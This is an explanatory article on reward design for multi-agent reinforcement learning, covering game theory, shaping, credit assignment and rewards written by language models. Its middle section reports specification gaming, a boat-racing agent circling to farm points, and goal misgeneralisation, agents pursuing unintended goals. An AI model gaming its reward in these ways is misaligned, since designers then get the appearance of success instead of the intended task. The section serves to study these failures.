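# Reward Design for Several Learning Agents: Adversaries, Allies and What Each Agent Comes to Pursue

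## Rewards, goals and games with several learners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to make the rewards larger. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents into one environment, where they learn at the same time. The agents might be players in a video game, robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or, more recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots. Reward design means choosing the rewards so that the agents do what their designer intended. With several agents this becomes a different kind of problem, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and their behaviour is changing too.

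### A single learner

At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show all or part of the environment's state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A chess program might receive a reward only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

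An agent that looked only at its next reward could not learn chess, where almost every move earns nothing. Learning algorithms therefore aim at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the return.

The learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy, which need never receive the reward as an input. When training ends, the rewards usually stop too, and the policy stays as it is. "The agent maximises reward" therefore describes the direction in which training pushed the policy. The finished policy may or may not contain anything resembling the pursuit of reward.

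### From one learner to a game

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as N agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor, and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) for each agent i. Each agent's reward can therefore depend on every agent's actions. The smallest Markov games have one state and last one move, so a table can show the whole game.

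A single learner in a fixed environment has a best policy. In a game there is only a best reply to what the others are doing: in rock-paper-scissors, paper is the perfect answer to an opponent who always plays rock and a hopeless one to an opponent who always plays scissors. Game theorists deal with this by looking for sets of policies that are best replies to one another. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. The policies π₁*, …, π_N* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

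Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*).

An equilibrium is stable because no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but its outcome can still be very bad. Judging outcomes requires a second measure, and the most common is total welfare, W = V₁ + … + V_N. Some research uses the average over agents instead, which ranks outcomes the same way if the number of agents is fixed. Both measures ignore distribution, so 5 for one agent and 0 for the other counts the same as 2.5 each.

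Researchers often train an agent against, or alongside, copies or earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) notes a looser sense of the term, in which the agents share a learning algorithm but each develops its own policy, and a stricter one, in which they share the policy as well.

### Three incentive structures

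How the agents' reward functions relate to one another determines what kind of game they are in. In the simplest case, a team reward, every agent receives the same number, R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N. Suppose two robots have to push a crate that is worth 4 at the loading dock on the left and 2 at the shelf on the right. In each cell, the first number is robot A's reward and the second is robot B's.

| | B pushes left | B pushes right |
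|---|---|---|
| **A pushes left** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A pushes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A team reward removes the conflict of interest between the robots, since neither can gain at the other's expense, but it does not solve the problem of coordination. The table has a poor equilibrium in which both have learnt to push right, because either one that switches alone gets 0 instead of 2.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Players A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ.

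| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability 1/2, and each has an expected reward of 0. Total welfare is 0 in all four cells, so it is no use as a guide here.

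In all other games, called mixed-motive, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources and receive a small penalty for every step. If both are rewarded for every item, the best plan is to divide the field and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for the items it picks up itself, an agent may do better by first running for the item nearest its partner, even though collecting everything then takes longer. Changing only the reward turns a cooperative game into a mixed-motive one.

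### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game takes its name from a story in which the police question two prisoners separately and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (betrays). With the usual numbers, where more is better:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

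If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B cooperates with probability q, A gets 1 + 4q on average by defecting and 3q by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q, so A should defect whatever it expects B to do. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

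By defecting, A gains 2 and B loses 3 if B cooperates, while A gains 1 and B loses 4 if B defects. Total welfare therefore drops from 6 to 5 with the first defection and from 5 to 2 with the second. Each player responds correctly to its own reward, but that reward leaves out the larger effect of its action, which is the other player's loss. Games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly, are called social dilemmas. Richer versions spread the choice over many steps of a Markov game.

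Self-play does not by itself prevent mutual defection. When an algorithm credits each copy with only that copy's reward, defecting yields more reward at every value of q, so the algorithm pushes both copies toward defection.

A designer can change this game by changing the rewards. If each agent receives the sum of the two payoffs, the four cells become 6, 5, 5 and 2 for both agents, and cooperation is the better choice whatever the other does. If each agent receives its own payoff minus the other's, the game is zero-sum and defection is always the better choice. Changing the rewards can also change how agents play video games. Maisonhaute and colleagues cite experiments with Pong in which agents under a fully competitive reward learnt to hit angled shots off the walls, and rallies were shorter than under other rewards.

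### Intention, reward, behaviour and goal

So far we have treated the reward as what the designer wants, but the two rarely match exactly. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for example a robot that carries a mug across a room in reasonable time and breaks nothing. The design specification is the formula the designer writes down, perhaps a bonus for keeping clear of objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does.

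A fourth item, the learned goal, becomes necessary once the agent meets situations that its training did not include. It is what the agent's behaviour works towards after training, in both new and familiar situations. Behaviour in training does not identify this goal, because several goals can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end, with a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. At γ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns a return of 30 and constant defection 14, so the agent learns to cooperate. It may have learnt to seek its own reward, to raise the total for both players, or to do as its partner does. All three goals lead to cooperation with this partner. With a partner that always cooperates, the first goal leads to defection once the agent has found that the partner does not retaliate,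 while the other two still lead to cooperation. With a partner that always defects, only the second goal leads to cooperation.

Saying that an agent has a goal in this sense need not imply that it has desires. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and explicitly does not require the agent to represent the goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger definition, in which the network represents its goals internally, either in an explicit model of reward or in something that serves the same function. The behavioural definition is easier to test, and it is the one that most experiments can support. Its weakness is that behaviour may fit more than one goal even in a new situation, so the reliability of an attribution depends on the range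 of situations in which the agent has been observed.

A reward can fail to capture what the designer intended, or an agent can learn a goal that differs from the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of the first problem from the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. The intended task was to finish the race as fast as possible, but the agent also received points for hitting green blocks along the track. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning. The agent learnt to go round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

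The second kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent whose training reward was correct competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Going right had earned as much in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

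Calculating the written reward in the situation where the trouble appears can distinguish a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralisation. The reward was high for the boat, where it was misspecified, and low for the coin-runner, which had learned the wrong goal. A low reward can also come from plain incompetence, as when an agent gets stuck in a corner, and both Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues exclude such cases from goal misgeneralisation. Incompetence needs a different remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a better internal model of the environment helps an agent that plans badly, but could make things worse if the agent plans well towards the wrong goal.

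The two failures are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their broad definition a coin that never moves is a specification flaw. The term "wrongly written reward" is clearer if it refers only to the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the two failures can also occur together, when an imperfect reward produces a goal that then generalises badly. The most recent reward also does not determine the goal on its own. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents that had first learnt to seek one coloured shape and then another still favoured features of the first, even where the second stage had not rewarded those features.

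### Training incentives and instructed incentives

Language models add a complication because there are two ways to give them an incentive. A training incentive is pressure from rewards that changed the model. For example, a developer can have a model play thousands of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, use its points as the reward, and adjust its parameters after each batch. An instructed incentive is a goal or stake stated in the prompt (the text the model receives as input), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An experimenter can create one by describing the game to a finished model and adding a line such as "get as many points as you can".

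Both models may defect, and a table of results would not show the difference. Defection under an instruction is evidence about how the model follows instructions, which it learned in earlier, different training. The incentive disappears when the instruction is removed from the prompt. Defection after training on points raises the harder question of whether the model will also act selfishly in settings where nobody has mentioned points. We cannot infer how training on points affects a model from how a model behaves under an instruction.

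Instructing a model does not guarantee that it will pursue the intended goal either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt with ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. The examples fitted two rules equally well, "ask for what is missing" and "ask something first", and Gopher's behaviour matched the second without any reward or change to its parameters.

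## Why a reward that works for one agent can fail with several

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two agents to play it together. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only the screen, and treated the other paddle as part of the environment. The player who let the ball past always received −1. They varied only ρ, the reward for the player who scored. With ρ = +1, the game is ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. With ρ = −1, both players lose the same amount whenever the ball goes out, so they share a team reward.

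The table shows selected measurements taken after training, averaged over ten games, from the preprint of the same title by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015).

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
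| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

At ρ = −1, the angled shots of competitive play had almost disappeared. The agents passed the ball horizontally, and in some rallies both moved to the upper edge of the screen and kept the ball going indefinitely. They did not always manage this, so the average of 655 hits has a spread of ±543.

The agents also stopped serving. After a point, the player who scored has to press a button to relaunch the ball, and when ρ is zero or less, no exchange can bring a positive reward. Play resumed only when one of the occasional random actions pressed the button, which took about 400 frames. The experimenters wanted the ball in play for as long as possible, but their reward penalised only losing it, so the agents could avoid the penalty by not serving.

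Between the two extremes, play did not change in proportion to ρ. At ρ = −0.5, an endless rally is the best outcome for both agents, since it carries no penalty, while every lost ball gives one agent −0.5 and the other −1. Yet rallies averaged only 6.2 hits, slightly fewer than under full competition. Tampuu and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that expects the rally to break down anyway does better by trying to score, losing 0.5 instead of 1. The 2017 version of the study rescaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong at every ρ, and still found a sudden jump in rally length at ρ = −0.75.

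### Several stable outcomes from one reward

The stag hunt is a small game with the same kind of risk. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B hunts stag with probability p, A can expect 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare. The stag is the better choice only if 4p > 3, so B must join with a probability above 0.75. If both hunt stag, neither gains by leaving, because that would replace 4 with 3. If both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone, because that would replace 3 with 0. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. (In a third equilibrium each hunts stag with probability exactly 0.75, but the slightest change in either policy tips the players towards one of the other two.)

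Suppose two learners start by choosing at random. At p = 0.5 the stag yields 2 on average and the hare 3, so both shift towards the hare. That lowers p, which makes the stag an even worse choice. Each learner responds correctly to the other throughout, yet they end up with 3 each instead of the 4 they could have had. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the tendency of noisy independent learning to select the risk-dominant equilibrium among the known obstacles to applying single-agent methods to games.

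A single learner may also have several best policies, but they all earn the same return, so it doesn't matter which one it finds. It can get stuck on a worse policy, but in a small, fixed environment standard algorithms escape it if they try every action often enough. In the stag hunt, however, more experience with a partner that hunts hare only confirms that hunting hare is the right choice. The two reward functions determine which outcomes are stable, but which of these the agents reach depends on their starting policies and the course of learning.

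Rewarding both hunters with the sum of their payoffs helps, but does not remove the problem. The sum is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they split up. Hunting stag now brings 3 + 5p on average and hunting hare 6 − 3p, so hunting stag is better once p exceeds 0.375. Learners that start at p = 0.5 would move towards hunting stag, but two that have already settled on hare would keep hunting hare.

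Separate learners can fail to coordinate even when the equilibria are equally good. If the two robots from the previous section could earn 4 at either the loading dock or the shelf, a central planner controlling both could pick either destination. Robots that learn separately might not agree, with one pushing left and the other right. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating such a game as one decision problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of the best joint actions each learner will choose.

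### Each learner changes the other's problem

Learning from experience works best in a stationary environment, where the same action in the same state keeps leading to the same results, at least on average. An environment with several learners usually is not stationary, even if the rules of the game never change. In matching pennies, player A earns a reward for showing heads while player B tends to show heads, but B is learning to show tails. According to Garrido-Merchán, the common assumption that each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem is exactly true if the other agents are frozen, but false if they are learning.

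A short calculation with matching pennies shows how badly a reward that works for one agent can fail with two. Suppose A shows heads with probability ½ + x and B with probability ½ + y. A's expected reward is then 4xy and B's is −4xy, and at the equilibrium x and y are both 0. To simplify the algebra, we can drop the factor 4 and let x and y be any numbers, so that A controls x and receives xy, while B controls y and receives −xy. The only equilibrium is still x = y = 0.

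Let both players learn by gradient ascent, a method in which each moves its own number a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the slope of −xy with respect to y is −x. If both take a step of size h at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x + hy and y′ = y − hx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

x′² + y′² = (x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

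because the terms +2hxy and −2hxy cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²), which is greater than 1. With h = 0.1 the distance grows by about half a percent per step, so players that start at distance 1 are at about 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot reverse it.

Each player's step would improve its own payoff if the other player did not move. With y fixed, for example, A's step raises A's payoff by hy². The problem arises because both move at once, so a designer who checked each reward function separately would find no fault in either. If the players instead take turns making small steps, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Other learning rules do better in this game, including some in which each learner anticipates the other's next update. But Garrido-Merchán also lists impossibility results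 for "uncoupled" rules, in which an agent's updates don't use the other agents' rewards. Under standard conditions, these results rule out a general guarantee that such learners will reach a Nash equilibrium.

A changing opponent can also be useful. Tampuu and colleagues compared their competitive Pong agent, trained in two-player games, with one trained against the game's fixed built-in player. The competitive agent learned more slowly at first because neither side knew how to play, but after 50 epochs it won by an average of 21 to 2. The other agent had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in player. It lost on average to all four versions of a new hand-written opponent, while the competitive agent beat three of them and lost narrowly to the strongest.

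### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

A designer might try to steer the learners with reward shaping, but the extra rewards can backfire, as they did for the boat in Coast Runners. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding them safely. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

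F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that for a single agent this leaves the best policies unchanged.

To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

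Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the task ends, the final state must have potential 0.) The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore does not change, and the agent earns nothing extra in total by going round in circles.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping again shifts the return of each of agent i's policies by the same amount. Best replies therefore remain best replies, and the set of Nash equilibria does not change, however many agents receive shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse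 that any shaping reward without this form may change the equilibria in some game, though it can still be harmless in others.

The theorem does not cover which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that, for a common class of learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on behaviour as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of future reward. These initial estimates affect only how long learning takes when there is one learner that keeps exploring, but with several learners they can determine the outcome, as the starting value of p does in the stag hunt.

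One experiment used a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe branch, worth 9 to both, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. If they match with probability m, the risky branch is worth 20m − 10 on average, so it beats the safe branch only if m exceeds 0.95. Without shaping, the agents learned to match on the risky branch in 72 percent of cases. This rose to 100 percent with potentials that favoured the matching state. When the potentials favoured the mismatch, the agents never learned to match, and settled on the safe branch instead. They did not settle on mismatching because it is not an equilibrium and they lose the shaping bonus when they leave that state.

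Devlin and Kudenko then gave other agents plain bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch, and never took them back. These agents learned to mismatch, because doing so now earned 30 − 10 = 20, more than the 10 for matching. Unlike a bad potential, which can lead learners to a poor equilibrium of the original game, a bad bonus can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have. The 2011 proofs also assume that a state's potential stays the same throughout learning. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addresses this limitation.

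### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have begun to use language models to search for good potentials and bonuses. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare soup and share a reward of 20 for each delivery. A language model received a description of the task and wrote four short programs that each computed an extra reward for each agent at every step. The researchers checked the programs automatically for errors and unbounded values, then trained a new pair of agents with each one. They ranked the programs by the delivery reward alone, so a program could not rank higher merely by rewarding agents for hoarding ingredients. The language model then received the results, along with measures of how strongly the two agents' actions depended on each other and how evenly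 the extra rewards were split between them, and wrote four more programs.

The table shows the average delivery reward per 200-step episode for agents trained without extra rewards and for agents trained with the program selected from each round.

| Kitchen layout | No extra rewards | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
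| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came where the agents depended on each other most. In Forced Coordination they have to hand each other ingredients, and in Coordination Ring they can block each other in a circular corridor. Urgun and Gungor report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose nearly twelvefold, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode, but those figures give a 51-fold rise. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which fits both a twelvefold rise and the starting reward of 13 at 20 points per delivery.

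The comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The baseline agents had only the delivery reward, so the experiment shows that these extra rewards are better than none, but it doesn't show that they are better than extra rewards designed by a person. *ARMS* (2026) presents another automatic shaping method for teams and compares it with potential-based shaping, which is a harder test. Urgun and Gungor report the spread across evaluation episodes, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Selecting the best of several programs also favours the shaped agents unless the baseline gets as many attempts.

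Their checks do not require the programs to have the potential-based form either, so the equilibrium guarantee does not apply. Ranking by deliveries offers some protection, but only against failures that appear in the test kitchens. In principle, shaping can be automated without losing the guarantee. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its shaping from a potential function and restates the proof that this leaves the equilibria unchanged.

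In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) make the much larger claim that hand-made reward functions for multi-agent systems are becoming obsolete. They expect people to describe what they want in ordinary language, and language models to turn the description into rewards and revise them as the agents' behaviour changes. Their best evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks and outperformed human experts on 83 percent. Newer models may well do better, but this evidence comes mainly from single agents, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct multi-agent demonstrations remain limited. Their paper is a position paper that proposes five experiments and reports no results. One experiment would make the comparison that the Overcooked study lacks, between language-model rewards and expert-designed ones on multi-agent tasks,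 with ten training runs per condition.

For now, the evidence supports only the claim that language models can take over much of the work of writing and testing shaping rewards. In the Overcooked study, people still supplied the delivery reward used to judge every program. Instructions in ordinary language leave similar choices open. Su and colleagues note that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and different models may write different rewards from it. Having a model write the reward also does not remove the problems of the stag hunt or matching pennies, which arise from the game and the learning process. Su and colleagues expect a hybrid approach in the near term, in which engineers refine what the models write.

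### Reward design and mechanism design

In the field of mechanism design, economists have long studied the similar problem of choosing rules under which self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to you. If the highest rival bid is 8, a bid of 10 wins the item for 8, and bidding more would not improve the price. If it is 12, a bid of 10 loses, but winning would mean paying 12 for an item worth 10 to you. Bidding your true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

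A rule like this avoids many of the problems of having several learners. If one action is best whatever the others do, an agent does not have to guess which equilibrium they are heading for, and that action stays best as they learn. A reward designer can do this in the stag hunt by guaranteeing 3.5 to any agent that hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then brings 3.5 + 0.5p on average, which is more than 3 for every p, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Once both agents have learned to hunt stag, the designer never has to give the guaranteed reward. Potential-based shaping could not achieve this, because it preserves every equilibrium, including hunting hare together.

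*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) combines the two approaches in one framework. A designer searches for changes to the rewards of self-interested learners that lead to the best outcome by a chosen measure, such as total welfare. The designer may change the equilibria, or may keep them the same and steer the learners towards the best one. Potential-based shaping is a special case, except that here the designer searches for the shaping function instead of fixing it in advance.

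Reward design differs from mechanism design in two ways. An auctioneer does not know what the item is worth to each bidder and cannot change it, while a reward designer sets the agents' payoffs directly. However, mechanism designers usually assume that participants will play an equilibrium, but learning agents may circle around one or settle on the wrong one.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism has a particularly close counterpart in reward design. The mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, charges each participant the amount by which its presence reduces the total benefit to everyone else. Garrido-Merchán matches this charge to the counterfactual baseline used to train teams of agents, which estimates what the team would have achieved if one agent had acted differently.

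## Dividing a team's reward among its members

A team reward removes conflicts of interest between agents, but it depends on everyone's actions, so it carries little information about what any one agent did right. This is the credit assignment problem. The reward may fall after a useful action because a teammate blundered at the same time. Du and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which one agent earns the reward while another acts unhelpfully, and the shared reward doesn't show which of them was responsible. They also note that individual rewards are easier to learn from, but such rewards can bring back the social dilemmas that a team reward removes. A designer therefore needs a signal that reflects each agent's contribution without giving any agent a reason to act against the team.

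### The lazy agent

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studied the problem with pairs of agents in small grid worlds. In one task, Fetch, the agents collect items on one side of a map and carry them to the other. The team receives 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and the best plan is for one agent to collect while the other returns. Each agent sees only a five-by-five window of squares.

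One of their methods used a single learner to choose both agents' actions. The learner could end up with one active agent and one that contributed almost nothing, even though controlling both ought to make coordination easy. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. Once the first agent has learnt something useful, the second agent's exploration interferes with the first agent's behaviour and lowers the team reward, so the learner discourages the second agent from exploring. In their example, a football team's reward is the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so it learns to stop shooting and has no chance to improve.

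The lazy agent's behaviour comes from a failure in the learning process, though it looks like free-riding. A person who free-rides on a group project saves effort, but the reward function here doesn't penalise effort, so the agent gains nothing by doing less. The reward function is correct in this case, because the agent would receive more reward if it learnt to help.

Training the agents separately on the team reward can also reinforce behavior that did not contribute to that reward. If an agent receives points for a delivery that its partner made out of sight, the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards and expect the problem to get worse in larger teams, where most rewards have nothing to do with any given agent.

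### Three robots and four rules

Suppose three robots have to cover three targets, A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 4. Each target counts once, however many robots cover it. Robots 1 and 2 are at A and robot 3 is at B, so the total is 16. If robot 1 moves to C, the total rises to 20, the highest possible. The table shows what robot 1 receives, and what all three robots receive together, under each of four rules.

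| Rule | Robot 1 stays at A | Robot 1 moves to C | Sum of all payments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 16 | 20 | 48, 60 |
| Equal split of each target | 5 | 4 | 16, 20 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 | 16, 20 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 | 6, 20 |

Under the equal split, robot 1 would lose one point by making the move that gains the team four. Sharing B with robot 3 would give it only 3, so it has no better option than staying. Robots 2 and 3 cannot gain by moving either, so the wasteful arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. The best arrangement is not an equilibrium, because a robot at C could raise its reward from 4 to 5 by joining the one at A.

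The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a more principled way to divide a total. It gives each robot the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the robots could arrive. When robots 1 and 2 are both at A, robot 1 adds 10 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so it receives 5. At C it adds 4 in every order, so it receives 4. These shares match the equal split because robots at the same target are interchangeable. The Shapley value divides the credit for each result fairly, but this does not guarantee that the robots will reach the best result.

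An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent's contribution. Without robot 1, robots 2 and 3 still earn 16, so robot 1 receives 16 − 16 = 0 at A and 20 − 16 = 4 at C, and it now gains by moving from A to C.

This agreement with the team's interest is no coincidence. Let T be the team's result, aᵢ agent i's action and a₋ᵢ everyone else's. The difference reward is

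Dᵢ = T(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − T(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where cᵢ is a fixed default. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the second term by removing the agent altogether, while other work has it take a default action. Either way, the second term does not depend on what agent i actually does. If agent i changes its action, Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as T. If robot 1's default were to go to C, for example, it would receive 16 − 20 = −4 for staying and 20 − 20 = 0 for moving, and the gap would still be 4.

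David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed difference rewards around 2000, judged an agent's reward by its alignment and learnability. A reward is aligned if any change in the agent's action that raises it also raises the team's result. Learnability measures how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's. The team reward is perfectly aligned but has low learnability, especially in large teams. The equal split is easier to learn from because it depends only on who is at the robot's own target, but it is not aligned.

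Learnability matters more as the team grows. Suppose ten copies of this task run at separate sites, with one reward for all thirty robots. If the robots at the other nine sites choose targets at random, their combined result has a standard deviation of about 13, which makes robot 1's gain of 4 hard to detect. The difference reward removes this noise because the other nine sites add the same amount to both terms, and those amounts cancel.

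Difference rewards have the same Nash equilibria as the team reward, including the bad ones, because they leave each agent's best replies unchanged. In the crate example from the first section, two robots that have learnt to push the crate to the less valuable shelf would still lose by switching alone. The proof of alignment also covers only a single decision. Over many steps, an agent's earlier actions affect the state in which the designer calculates the second term. In principle, an agent could raise its later difference rewards by making its teammates depend on it, for example by blocking a corridor so that only it can reach a target.

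### Why the payments do not add up

In the original arrangement, robots 1 and 2 each receive a difference reward of 0, because the team would lose nothing if only one of them left, and robot 3 receives 6. These rewards add up to 6, although the team's reward is 16. Difference rewards can also add up to more than the team's reward. If two hunters catch a stag worth 8 that neither could have caught alone, each receives a difference reward of 8, for a total of 16.

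Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyzes a related problem in economics, in which the members of a group choose how hard to work, find effort burdensome, and can't be observed individually. Holmström proved that, under standard conditions, no rule that divides the group's output exactly among its members makes the best levels of effort a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose two partners each choose an effort e, which adds e to their joint output and costs the person making it e²/2. At effort e, further effort costs e per unit and produces 1 per unit, so the partners do best together if both choose e = 1. But if they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces and stops at e = ½. For both to choose 1, each would have to receive the full value of any extra output, so the partnership would pay out 2 for every extra 1 it produced. Holmström's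 solution was to bring in an outsider who absorbs the difference between output and payments.

In a simulation, the designer can easily play this part, because rewards are only numbers and nothing prevents the designer from giving out 48 points for a result of 16. Exact division becomes a constraint when the rewards stand for money or another limited resource. Even then, the theorem does not strictly apply to the three robots, because the rule for dividing the reward can depend on where each robot is. A rule that gives all of A's value to robot 2 divides the total exactly, but treats two identical robots differently. Under this rule, robot 1 goes to C, where it earns 4 instead of 0.

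### COMA's counterfactual baseline

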